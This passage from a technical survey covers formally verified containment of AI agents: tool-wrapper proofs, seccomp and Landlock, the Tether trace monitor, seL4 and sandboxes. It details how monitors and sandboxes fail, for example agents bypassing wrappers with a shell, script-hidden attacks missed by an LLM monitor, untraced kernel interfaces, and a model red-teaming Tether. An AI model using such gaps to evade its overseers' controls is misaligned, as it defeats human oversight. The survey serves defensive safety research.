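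The remaining assumption is isolation, meaning that the agent can affect the world, the records or a running tool only through calls that the Airlock executes. Without isolation, an agent could delete messages while a tool was reading the mailbox, so the tool's model would have to allow for anything an agent might do while the tool runs. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, with isolation, every state a tool can reach with the agent present is one it could also reach with the agent absent. People can therefore check the tools once and rely on the result for any agent. For isolation, they suggest a container or lightweight virtual machine with no network route except, if the contract allows it, to the company that runs the model, so the proof at the tool boundary depends on this lower-level mechanism.

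The method also requires agents to find the proofs. No general procedure can prove or disprove every statement that might arise from a contract, and an agent that can't find a proof in time can't act. Ciliberto and colleagues leave measuring how often this happens to future work. These failures would make the agent less useful but would not weaken the guarantee.

### Conformance profiles

Each of these proofs concerns one design, whereas a conformance profile lists requirements that any implementation should meet, usually with tests. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a profile for high-risk actions such as payments. It ties each approval to the exact final action, the policy versions, the evidence and the time. If someone approves a payment and the agent then changes the recipient, the approval no longer applies. An approval can lead to a single-use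 permission.

The reference implementation, which handles money transfers, passed 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks, including some on how permissions expire and change. In each of 100 additional trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) provides a machine-readable profile and software that tests a live service through ordinary web requests. The protocol saves an agent's changes as drafts by default, so the software can test how a service handles changes without applying them. These tests examine the deployed service, which the PocketFlow theorem does not cover.

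Wu and colleagues state that meeting their profile does not establish complete mediation or show that the tool carries out the approved action faithfully. For example, a payment service could pass every test while an agent with an unrestricted shell and a copy of the bank credentials bypassed the service to make payments.

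## System-call filters and system-call tracing

An agent with an unrestricted shell can bypass a tool wrapper, and checking system calls closes that route. But the policy's terms then have to be translated into numbered calls and memory addresses. A filter checks each call separately, and proofs cover most of the steps from a filter rule to the machine code that enforces it. Tracing collects all of a command's calls to work out what the command did. It can enforce much richer policies, but its translation between policy terms and system calls has so far been tested but not proved correct.

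### What a seccomp filter receives

Each time a process makes a system call, the kernel gives the process's seccomp filter a 64-byte record. The record holds the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments (Wang, Lazar et al., *Jitk*, 2014). The filter returns a number that determines how the kernel handles the call. The filter in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, makes `open` fail with an error, allows harmless calls such as `getpid`, and kills the process if it makes a call that no rule mentions.

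A filter can check arguments that are plain numbers. For example, `open` takes a number that specifies whether to open the file for reading or writing, so a filter could allow opening files only for reading. But for a file's name, the record holds only an address in memory. If the coding agent's program keeps the name at address 5000, the record is the same whether that address holds `/work/main.py` or the path of the user's saved passwords, so the filter has to allow both reads or refuse both. David and colleagues make this argument about two sequences with the same observable parts, and here it applies to a single call.

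Filters deliberately can't follow pointers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this avoids races in which a program changes the memory between the check and the call. A filter can also hand a call to a supervising process outside the kernel. That process can read the name, but must then handle the races itself.

A filter should always check the processor architecture as well as the call number, because some processors support several conventions for making system calls, and the same number can stand for different calls under each. A filter that checks only the number may allow a call that its author meant to forbid. The documentation describes this as the biggest pitfall. Programs can also perform a few operations, such as reading the clock, through code that the kernel places in their memory. These operations make no system call, so the filter never runs. On a machine where the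 same operation does need a system call, the filter may kill a program that worked elsewhere.

If a process installs more than one filter, the kernel applies the most restrictive result, so adding a filter never permits anything new. A filter keeps no memory between runs, so it can't count the coding agent's three steps. It could still block the agent's network connections and its attempts to open files for writing.

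### What Landlock adds

Landlock can distinguish between files in cases where seccomp can't. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) sets out the principle that Landlock's rules control access to kernel objects and leave the arguments of system calls to seccomp. Landlock checks access after the kernel has found the file that a name refers to. It ties access rights to the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, which is the same for all of the file's names.

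A rule that lets the coding agent read `/work` is attached to that folder. When the agent opens `/work/src/main.py`, the kernel checks for rules on the file and on the folders above it, and one rule that grants the read is enough. A process can add more sets of rules, up to 16 layers, and every layer must grant access. A team could therefore add its own limits to a company's, and the combination would be at least as strict as either.

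When rights depend on folders, a program could gain the right to read a file by moving it to a folder where reading is allowed. Landlock therefore refuses a move or a new link if the file would gain rights at its destination. Its first version refused all moves and links between folders.

According to Salaün's user documentation, the effects that Landlock can't yet restrict include `stat`, which reports details such as a file's size, and `chmod`, which changes a file's permissions. If the coding agent's specification forbids looking up the size of a file outside `/work`, Landlock does not enforce that restriction. Its network rules specify port numbers, not hosts, so they can't confine the web-testing agent to example.com. Landlock also can't limit the number of steps, because its rules do not refer to what a program has already done.

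Enforcement also depends on the kernel version. Before the third version of its interface, for example, Landlock could not stop programs from truncating files (deleting part or all of their contents). Salaün advises developers to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. This protects users as far as possible, but the same program is less tightly confined on an older kernel, so a refinement proof would have to state which version it assumes.

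### Jitk: from a rule to machine code

A developer's rule goes through several translations before the kernel enforces it. The developer, or a software library, expresses the rule as a program for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple virtual machine inside the kernel that originally selected network packets. The application passes this program to the kernel as a sequence of bytes. The kernel either interprets the program or uses a just-in-time compiler to turn it into faster machine code. An error in any of these steps may make the kernel enforce a different rule from the one the developer wrote. Because the code runs with the kernel's privileges, an error can also endanger the whole machine.

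Wang and colleagues collected examples of bugs from Linux and BSD systems. One Linux compiler replaced division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift. This shortcut had worked for the numbers used in another part of the kernel, but it is not correct in general. It gave 1 for 65,536 divided by 65,537, which should round down to 0. Linux developers disabled the shortcut for BPF. In another case, the kernel decoded the submitted bytes incorrectly, treating the code for one data size as the code for another.

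Jitk replaces these translations with verified ones, which Wang and colleagues wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Coq. Developers write a policy as a list of rules, such as "allow `getpid`", with a default action for every other call. Let p be the policy, f the filter, b the filter's bytes and n the machine code, and let x ≈ y mean that y preserves the meaning of x. The chain has three links:

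- If the policy compiler translates p into f, then p ≈ f.
- If the application encodes f as b, then the kernel decodes b as f.
- If the kernel's compiler translates f into n, then f ≈ n.

It follows that for any policy that Jitk accepts, the machine code enforces the policy as written.

The link from f to n took the most work. Wang and colleagues first tried to translate BPF directly into processor instructions but found the proof too difficult. A BPF jump skips a number of instructions, whereas an x86 jump skips a number of bytes, which depends on the lengths of the instructions in between. They therefore translated BPF into Cminor, an intermediate language of CompCert, a C compiler that already had a correctness proof. They proved by simulation that each step of the filter corresponds to steps of the Cminor program. CompCert's proof covers the translation from Cminor to assembly code, so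 the two refinements are stacked, as in IronFleet.

The kernel must also be safe from filters written by an attacker. In the formal definition of BPF, a jump over k instructions has a meaning only if more than k instructions remain, so a checker has to reject any filter that could reach an undefined step. It requires every jump to go forward and stay inside the filter, every memory access to stay in bounds, and the last instruction to return a result. A filter with only forward jumps can't loop. Wang and colleagues prove that every filter the checker accepts terminates and that its machine code uses a bounded amount of stack memory.

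Attempting the proofs exposed mistakes in Jitk. Several jumps were off by one, and the first version did not check for division by zero. The team had to fix these errors before it could complete the proofs. The finished prototype had 420 lines of specification, 520 of implementation and 2,300 of proof. It added about 20 milliseconds to an OpenSSH login, mainly because the kernel had to start a separate program to compile the filter. Once compiled, the filter ran faster than under the kernel's interpreter. Installing it and making a million system calls took 691 milliseconds instead of 771.

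The proof still relies on the assembler, Coq, the tools that turn Coq definitions into a running program, and the rest of the kernel, which must fill in the 64-byte record correctly and enforce the filter's decision. The encoder and decoder could also implement the byte format wrong in the same way, because the proof only shows that one reverses the other. The proof also does not guarantee that Jitk accepts every reasonable filter. An older NetBSD checker rejected all filters that used multiplication, and such a checker would satisfy all of Jitk's theorems.

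### Verifying the compilers in Linux

Jitk was a research prototype that replaced part of the kernel, and it did not support x86-64, the architecture of most desktop computers and servers. *Specification and verification in the field* (Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, 2020) instead verified the kind of BPF compiler that Linux already used. Its framework, Jitterbug, combines a precise definition of a correct BPF compiler with an automated way to prove that a compiler meets it. The researchers used Jitterbug to build and verify a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors, and they found and fixed 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing compilers. Linux adopted the new compiler and all the fixes.

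A talk on related work, Nelson's *Eliminating bugs in BPF JITs using automated formal verification* (2020), reports more than 30 bugs that the group found with its earlier framework, Serval. The bugs were in compilers for 32-bit and 64-bit x86 and Arm processors and for 64-bit RISC-V, all of which had already been through the kernel's tests. According to the slides by Nelson, van Geffen and colleagues, those tests and random testing prevent many bugs, but there are too many cases to try them all. A compiler has to translate every possible filter into machine code that handles every possible input correctly.

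Jitterbug's proofs cover only the compiler, which Nelson and colleagues describe as "a verified component within a large, unverified system". BPF programs for networking and tracing can do more than seccomp filters, and the kernel relies on a separate verifier to reject unsafe ones before they run. *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021) notes that bugs in this verifier can let malicious programs through. A correct compiler would translate such programs faithfully.

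| Link in the chain | Jitk | Jitterbug |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rule to filter | proved | not covered |
| Passing the filter to the kernel | proved that decoding reverses encoding | not covered |
| Filter to machine code | proved as far as assembly code | proved for the compilers it verifies |
| Kernel fills in the record and obeys the answer | assumed | assumed |
| System calls to the effects in the agent's policy | not covered | not covered |

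The last row is the event mapping. Jitk can prove that the machine code enforces "allow `open`", but the coding agent's specification is about reading files under `/work`, and no filter can express that.

### Tether: running a command before deciding

A filter also has to allow or block each call before the program makes the next one. Reading a company's inventory and sending a web request may each be harmless, but sending the inventory in the request is not. The text of a shell command often doesn't show what it will do, because the command may run a script that could do almost anything. Running the command would show this, but might also cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

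*Tether*, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and two universities published in November 2026, avoids this by running each command where its effects can still be undone. It works in four steps:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the machine's folders, using a Linux feature called OverlayFS. The command can read the existing files, but any changes it makes go into the layer.
2. A standard tool, `strace`, records the command's system calls, while a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
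3. Tether translates the calls and requests into a sequence of abstract actions, such as copying one file to another.
4. A monitor written in Lean checks the actions against the policy. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

A network request cannot be recalled once it is sent, so the proxy holds it while the monitor decides, from the actions inferred so far, whether the proxy should forward or drop it. If a background process outlives its command, Tether also pauses that process until the monitor has decided.

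Edit automata also hold actions back, but only when the program can continue without the result. The disposable layer removes this limit for file changes, because the command can read back what it has written before the changes become permanent.

### Eleven actions and their labels

The monitor's state consists of a map σ that gives the label of each file and network host, a label T that covers everything in the agent's context, and the agent's privilege level (ordinary user or administrator). Each label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and marks the data as Trusted or Untrusted.

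Tether uses 11 abstract actions. In the table, x ⊔ y is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both x and y. For instance, Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive.

| Actions | What happens | Main change to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| `read`, `recvNet` | data from a file or host enters the agent's context | T becomes T ⊔ the data's label |
| `write` | data from the agent goes into a file | the file's label becomes σ(file) ⊔ T |
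| `create` | a new file appears | its content gets the label T |
| `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` | data goes into a file without entering the context | the file gets the label of its sources, or a stricter one if its folder requires it |
| `delete` | a file disappears | its label returns to the lowest level |
| `sendNet`, `uploadNet` | data from the context or a file leaves for a host | none |
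| `escalatePrivilege` | the agent changes its privilege level | none, but the new level is recorded |

The separate action for copying is useful because an agent can move a sensitive file without reading it. T then stays the same, so the agent can continue with tasks that the policy would forbid if the agent had seen the file's contents.

To infer these actions, Tether keeps a list of the files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether reports `write` if the list is empty, `copy` if it holds one file and `concatenate` if it holds several. When a process prints output, which goes back to the agent, Tether reports a `read` of every file on the list. It reports a rename as a `copy` followed by a `delete`. For a network request, Tether reports actions for both the numerical address and the hostname, so a false name can't hide the real destination.

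Tether ignores reads of certain system files that every program makes when it starts, as long as nobody has modified the files. This partly solves the problem with `lint`, where one permitted event covers dozens of file reads. The program's other reads still appear as actions to check against the policy.

### One upload, first allowed and then denied

*Tether* illustrates the method with a company inventory, `data/servers.csv`, labelled Sensitive, and a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, labelled Public. A simple rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent proposes three commands:

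| Command | Abstract action | Report's label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload the report to api.github.com | `uploadNet` | Public | allow |
| copy the inventory over the report | `copy` | Public → Sensitive | allow |
| upload the report to api.github.com | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | deny |

The two uploads use the same command, file name and host, so a policy that judges each request separately, like those of Cedar and OpenShell, has to treat them alike. Tether's decision changes because the copy changed the report's label. Tether allows the copy because the user does not object to moving the inventory around on the machine.

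The same rule works if the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report. Each copy passes on the Sensitive label, so the monitor denies the upload however many copies the agent makes. The monitor still allows the agent to copy a public template and upload the copy.

Dogwood's rules can also refer to earlier actions, but they search an event log instead of keeping a label for each file. One rule can forbid uploading a file copied directly from the inventory. A chain of two copies needs another rule that matches both copies, and each type of copying needs its own patterns. With m types of copying and chains of up to k steps, *Tether* counts m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three types and up to three steps, this is 39, and a chain of four copies would match none of them. A rule against uploading anything written after the inventory was read would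 block all of these uploads, but it would also block uploading the public template.

Labels can also be too restrictive. If the agent prints the inventory, T becomes Sensitive. The agent could then put what it has read into a request, so a fuller version of the upload rule takes T into account and blocks uploads to unapproved hosts, even of public files.

### What Lean proves about the policy

The Lean definition of the policy is also the program that makes the decisions, so Tether, unlike Cedar, has no separate implementation to compare with a model. Tether's developers proved that, in the policy language, a rule that denies an action overrides rules that allow it, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. One policy can also require another, in which case no local rule can bypass the required policy.

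The policy for their experiments has 24 rules. Lean has checked that it maintains seven invariants, from any initial state and for runs of any length:

1. **No secret access:** if the agent's context holds no Secret data at the start, none ever enters it.
2. **No tainted escalation:** once the agent has observed Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change its privilege level.
3. **System integrity:** the agent can't modify, create or delete protected system files, apart from stated exceptions.
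4. **No tainted protected edits:** once the agent has observed Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the only protected files it can still change are caches.
5. **No exfiltration:** Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
6. **Host blocklist:** no data reaches a blocked host.
7. **Host allowlist:** if a task lists its permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

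Some of these invariants, such as the one about blocked hosts, nearly restate single rules. The exfiltration invariant is more informative because its formal statement traces data from action to action without using the monitor's labels. The proof would therefore fail if the labels could miss sensitive data on its way to a host.

### The unproved event mapping

All seven invariants concern sequences of abstract actions. If Tether overlooked the copy in the earlier example, the report would keep its Public label and the monitor would allow the second upload, without contradicting any of the theorems. To rule this out, the developers would need a refinement proof that connects Linux system calls to the abstract actions, and they do not have one.

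Such a proof would be hard because Linux programs can move data between files through ordinary reads and writes, chains of programs, transfers inside the kernel, duplicated file handles and several kinds of link. No general method can reconstruct exactly how data flows through a program from its system calls alone, so Tether deliberately overestimates the flow.

The developers tested the mapping by fuzzing, running it on many randomly generated cases. Each case begins with a graph of file operations, such as inventory to temporary file to report. The fuzzer converts the graph directly into the correct sequence of abstract actions. It also turns the graph into a shell script, choosing a random Linux mechanism for each operation, and runs it under Tether. The Lean monitor processes both the correct actions and those inferred from the run, and the fuzzer compares the final decisions and labels.

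Fuzzing can only try mechanisms that its authors included, so the developers also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to bypass the monitor in a small artificial environment. Testing exposed missing cases, such as hard links, which the developers fixed. Over three versions of Tether, the model's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. This result is encouraging, but the experiment had only ten tasks and one attacking model, so there may be other gaps in the mapping.

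### Results on recorded agent runs

Tether's developers evaluated it on two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which has system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, which has software engineering tasks in environments with several services. Each benchmark includes benign runs, in which an agent does only its assigned task, and adversarial runs, in which it also pursues a harmful side task. They replayed recorded runs step by step, using the same 24 rules for every task but different labels and permitted hosts for each.

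The evaluation included only runs in which Tether could capture every action and describe it using its abstract actions. Of these, Tether blocked all 344 adversarial runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 benign runs.

The developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, the language model monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 5. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

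| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With the policy in its instructions, Auto Mode blocked fewer benign runs than Tether but missed more attacks, partly because it treated hosts outside the permitted list inconsistently. Under either set of rules, it missed attacks hidden in scripts, because the command doesn't show what the script does. It could also give different verdicts on the same run when repeated.

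In most of Tether's 74 false positives, the policy arguably worked as written. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, for example while installing software. In another 7, it contacted a host that the task had not declared. The remaining 17 show a weakness of tracing. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

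The 100% figure depends heavily on the choice of runs, because it excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as malicious changes to code that the agent is allowed to edit. The developers report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a language model to inspect their content. The comparison with Auto Mode excludes such runs, although a language model's judgement should help most with them.

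Many other runs use databases or background processes, which Tether does not yet model. A stricter policy that bans both would intercept a further 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. This ban could also stop legitimate work, which the 4.7% false-positive rate does not include.

The policy may also fit these benchmarks unusually well. A language model proposed the rules, and the developers refined them on benchmark runs until the rules no longer blocked too much harmless work. The developers did not use the side tasks when they set each task's labels and permitted hosts, but the false-positive rate could still be higher on tasks that played no part in shaping the rules.

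### What tracing still has to trust

Some Linux interfaces transfer data without the usual read and write calls. These include shared memory and `io_uring`, which lets a program queue many operations for the kernel. Tether blocks these interfaces because it can't trace them. Tether stops tracing when a command ends, so a policy may have to forbid background processes that keep running afterwards. In the current version, the proxy can read encrypted web requests only when they go to the simulated services in the experiments.

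Tracing with `strace` is also slow. The developers suggest replacing it with a tracer built on BPF, which would add the kernel's BPF verifier and compiler to the trusted base. Jitterbug's proofs would then be relevant to Tether too, at least for the compiler.

Landlock might eventually cover some of the interfaces that Tether now blocks, but a Landlock rule written for the original `/work` might have no effect on the copy of `/work` that a command sees inside Tether's disposable layer. According to Salaün, a rule on one of the folders that OverlayFS combines does not apply to the combined folder, and a rule on the combined folder does not apply to the original folders.

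Tether's trusted base includes the Linux kernel, the tracing tool, the file layer, the proxy, the code that infers actions, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Tether does not cover attacks on the kernel or escapes from the sandbox, so its guarantees, like those of a seccomp filter or Landlock, hold only if the kernel behaves correctly.

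## Containers, hypervisors and kernels

Coding agents normally run on Linux, and nobody has proved that its kernel behaves correctly. Engineers can put another barrier, such as a hypervisor, between the agent's kernel and everything they want to protect. They can also replace the kernel with one small enough to verify.

### What each layer isolates

A container shares the host's kernel. If the coding agent's container shows only `/work`, the agent has no path to the file of saved passwords. The kernel can still read that file, so a kernel bug may expose it.

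Moon and Varshney cite the example of Copy Fail, a privilege escalation flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program with ordinary rights gain greater ones. It was disclosed in 2026, after nearly a decade in the kernel. Every container on an affected kernel, even a correctly configured one, had in its trusted base the false assumption that the kernel keeps programs within their assigned privileges.

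An agent that exploited such a flaw inside a virtual machine would control the guest system but would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* explains that Docker's sandboxes for agents are microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels, rather than ordinary containers. The trusted base then includes the hypervisor and any software outside the guest that handles its requests for disks, folders or network access.

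WebAssembly is an instruction format that isolates programs without a separate operating system. A program can use only its own block of memory and call only the functions its host supplies. This isolation depends on the correctness of the runtime, which translates the program into machine code and supplies those functions.

A microkernel reduces the amount of privileged code by keeping only a few basic mechanisms in the kernel and running file systems, network software and device drivers as ordinary programs, isolated from each other. This makes verification more practical because, according to *seL4*, the effort of verifying software grows roughly with the square of the size of its specification.

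### seL4 from specification to machine code

Programs on seL4 need capabilities to do almost anything. A capability is a token that identifies an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs can't forge them. Five of seL4's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, connect four descriptions of the kernel by refinement:

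| Description | Contents |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | what each system call does and how programs encode its arguments, without the kernel's internal data structures |
| Executable specification | the data structures and algorithms, which a tool translates from a prototype in the language Haskell |
| C code | the kernel as its programmers wrote it |
| Binary | the machine code that the processor runs |

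The first two proofs use forward simulation in Isabelle and depend heavily on invariants. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching every object would be slow, so the kernel instead checks whether the block's capability has any descendants in a tree that records which capabilities were derived from which.

Three invariants justify this shortcut. First, there is a capability to every object that contains references to other objects. Second, any capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. Third, if one object refers to another, the second object leads back to the first. If the block's capability has no descendants, the first two invariants imply that no object in the block refers to any other object. The third then implies that no other object refers to those in the block,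 so the kernel can reuse their memory.

Klein and colleagues proved over 150 invariants. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof relating the two specifications, and matching the steps took the rest.

A separate tool compares the C code with the binary, using the solvers Z3 and Sonolar. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the tool itself must be sound. In 2014 it could verify every function covered by the original proof when the compiler used moderate optimisation. At the kernel's usual optimisation level, it verified 214 of 266 functions. Moderate optimisation typically made system calls 15–25% slower.

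Together, these proofs imply that seL4 never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no system call can subvert it, whatever its arguments. As with havoc, the proof holds whatever user programs attempt.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. One defect involved a processor component that returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel handled this value correctly, but one check looked for zero. Many of the other defects were typos or misreadings of the executable specification.

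### The integrity theorem

A kernel could match its specification and still let one program overwrite another's memory, if the specification allowed it. Klein and colleagues therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification, including integrity: a program can't change anything it has no authority to change.

Their theorem uses a policy p that gives each program and object a label and lists the authority that each label has over others. Suppose the coding agent runs on seL4 with the labels Agent, Files and Network. The policy lets Agent send messages to a file server in Files but gives it no authority over Network. The agent needs a file server because seL4 does not implement files.

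The condition pas_refined(p, s) means that the capabilities and other access rights in state s grant no more authority than p allows. It also requires p to be well formed:

- The label of the running program has no control over any other label.
- No label can pass capabilities to another.
- Every label has full authority over itself.

Suppose a kernel step takes the system from state s to state s′, and pas_refined(p, s) holds. Klein and colleagues prove two results:

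- Authority confinement: pas_refined(p, s′) also holds, so no program has gained authority beyond the policy.
- Integrity: every change between s and s′ is one that p authorises for the running program.

The coding agent therefore can't alter the memory of the network software with its first system call. Authority confinement ensures that the same argument applies to every later call. This holds for any program the agent runs, including code it has just written. Because both results concern single steps, refinement transfers them from the specification to the C code.

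The file server needs a separate proof because it has access to the whole disk, and the kernel can't distinguish a request for `/work/main.py` from one for the saved passwords. Klein and colleagues allow for such trusted programs. Developers can apply the theorem to the agent and separately verify that the server does not misuse its greater authority.

This division of work addresses a weakness in the wrapper proofs. Moon and Varshney have to assume complete mediation, and Ciliberto and colleagues isolation. With a verified kernel, one could prove much of both assumptions by showing that the agent can reach the disk or network only by sending a message to a verified server. Integrity restricts changes but not reads, so a policy about secrets also needs seL4's information-flow proof.

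### Code, proof and effort

The original proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Klein and colleagues give the effort for the main parts of the project:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| proving that the C code refines the specification | 20.5 person-years, including 9 on general tools |
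| proving authority confinement and integrity | 7.4 person-months |
| verifying the binary | about 2 person-years |

The integrity proof, like the information-flow proof, took about a tenth of the effort estimated for a direct proof about the C code. This saving in effort is the main practical argument for refinement. Once the laborious refinement proof exists, researchers can prove further properties on a much simpler description.

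Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using their methods could verify a similar new kernel in 6 person-years. Later changes also took effort. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than about a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of development and another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof, because the new invariants had to hold throughout the kernel. By March 2026, according to *seL4*, the kernel had grown to 10,000–12,000 lines and the proofs to well over a million lines.

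### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. It also includes the code that manages the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of boot code. The integrity theorem applies only once the system has reached a state that matches the policy, so a mistake during booting could undermine it before the agent starts.

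The proof holds only if the hardware behaves as modelled. Many devices can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, and a network card that did so incorrectly could overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or access memory correctly, so their drivers need verification too. This is a substantial condition for an agent's sandbox, since fast disks and network cards commonly access memory this way.

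The proof also relies on a partly informal argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses pass through the hardware's address translation. The seL4 developers proved the conditions they believed were necessary, but the proof assistant could not confirm that their list was complete.

### seL4 in 2026

In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Together with earlier proofs of correctness and integrity, it shows that seL4's C code isolates programs on this widely used architecture, subject to the listed assumptions. According to the seL4 Summit 2026 abstracts, data from virtual processors and floating-point calculations can stay in the physical registers when the kernel switches between programs, and Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to show that this does not leak information.

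Proofcraft also finished verifying a version of seL4 that runs on RISC-V processors and can limit each program's share of processor time. In March, *seL4* still gave 2027 as the expected completion date for this work.

The main gap in seL4's proofs is multicore execution. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) describes seL4 as the "most highly assured operating system kernel", but "only when running on a single core". When several cores run kernel code at once, one core can change data between two steps of another, which the existing proofs do not account for.

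The seL4 developers are working on a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy stays close to the single-core kernel they have already verified. The multikernel may also be faster than the existing unverified multicore version, in which the cores share one kernel and a lock makes them take turns using it. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in the summit abstracts that this lock can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. Researchers at Riverside Research have a third design, which runs the kernel on one core and forwards system calls to it from the others. They have a prototype and a preliminary idea for a proof.

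seL4 already runs in aircraft, electric cars and national security systems. These systems usually have a fixed set of programs, whereas a coding agent installs software and starts new processes as it works. Zhu's Carrels project has built prototype containers on seL4 that a system can create, move and destroy while it runs. A developer could also run Linux and the agent together inside a virtual machine on seL4. The agent might then take over its own Linux kernel without gaining access to anything outside the virtual machine.

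### A verified hypervisor and WebAssembly runtimes

SeKVM is based on KVM, the part of Linux that lets it act as a hypervisor. Cloud companies already use KVM, which normally relies on the whole Linux kernel. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Shih-Wei Li and colleagues moved the operations that protect virtual machines into a small core of about 3,800 lines. They proved in Coq that this core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even if an attacker controls the rest of the host's Linux kernel. Unlike seL4's proofs, theirs covers multiprocessor hardware.

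This result protects virtual machines from the host and from each other, which is not quite the same as containing an agent. An agent that escaped into the host's Linux kernel could not read another virtual machine's memory, and Li and colleagues assume that virtual machines encrypt the data they send through that kernel. But the kernel still operates the disks and network, so the proven properties would not stop the agent from sending network requests or changing the host's own files.

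Proofs for WebAssembly cover different parts of the runtime. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a compiler proven to produce machine code that stays inside the sandbox's memory, whatever program it compiles. The proof does not cover functions the host supplies, such as one that opens files. *WaVe* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023) addresses those functions with a runtime whose verified code checks each request for memory, files or network access before passing it to the operating system. Its proof relies on a handwritten description of what the system calls do, which is part of the event mapping, and on the kernel carrying them out correctly.

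### The sandboxes that agents use

Anthropic builds its sandboxes largely from standard parts. The containers for its chat service use gVisor, which handles system calls in a separate program to reduce the container's contact with the host's kernel. Its coding agent uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The virtual machine for its office agent, Cowork, uses Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor.

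Cowork's virtual machine does not contain everything the agent uses. Anthropic first ran the whole agent loop inside it, but a failure during startup then made the product unusable. The loop now runs outside, as do local tool servers, some of which need access to programs on the host. The virtual machine still restricts the code that Cowork executes, but a proof of the hypervisor would not cover a tool server outside the virtual machine.

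Other developers combine similar layers. Zorz reports that AWS's Strands Box also uses Seatbelt. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces three prototypes that confine an agent's commands to permitted folders and hosts. One uses Apple's containers, another uses the machine emulator QEMU, and the third runs WebAssembly on Node.js rather than on a verified runtime such as vWasm or WaVe.

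Anthropic trusts gVisor and seccomp because they have long been exposed to capable attackers. It reports that these standard layers held up while a network proxy it had written itself failed. This record is meaningful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the layers isolate the agent. The sandboxes from Anthropic, AWS, Docker and Willison all appear to rely on layers that have been tested and reviewed but lack such a proof.

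### Can a sandbox give a universal guarantee?

Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strongest guarantee each can achieve. An empirical guarantee covers the cases people have tested, and a universal one covers every action the AI could take. They rate sandboxing as empirical and their own method, containment verification, as universal.

The rating fits the products Moon and Varshney name, such as Docker and bubblewrap, but not sandboxing in general. seL4's integrity theorem covers every program that an untrusted component could run and every system call it could make, so it is a universal guarantee by their definition. The seL4 theorem depends on assumptions about hardware and booting, but Moon and Varshney's theorem also depends on an assumption, complete mediation.

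The more useful difference is that seL4's theorem is about memory, messages and capabilities, while the PocketFlow theorem is about file paths and tool calls. A kernel proof can't show that a permitted message contains a permitted request. A wrapper proof doesn't rule out the agent bypassing the wrapper, and a verified kernel would considerably strengthen the sandbox that Moon and Varshney recommend around their framework.

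### An agent with broad permissions

Suppose the coding agent may edit every file in a company's repository and send requests to the service that hosts it. The agent could delete the code or upload confidential files to the wrong account without violating the integrity theorem, because the policy authorises each step. The kernel guarantees that the agent can't acquire more authority, but the agent can still do damage with the authority it already has.

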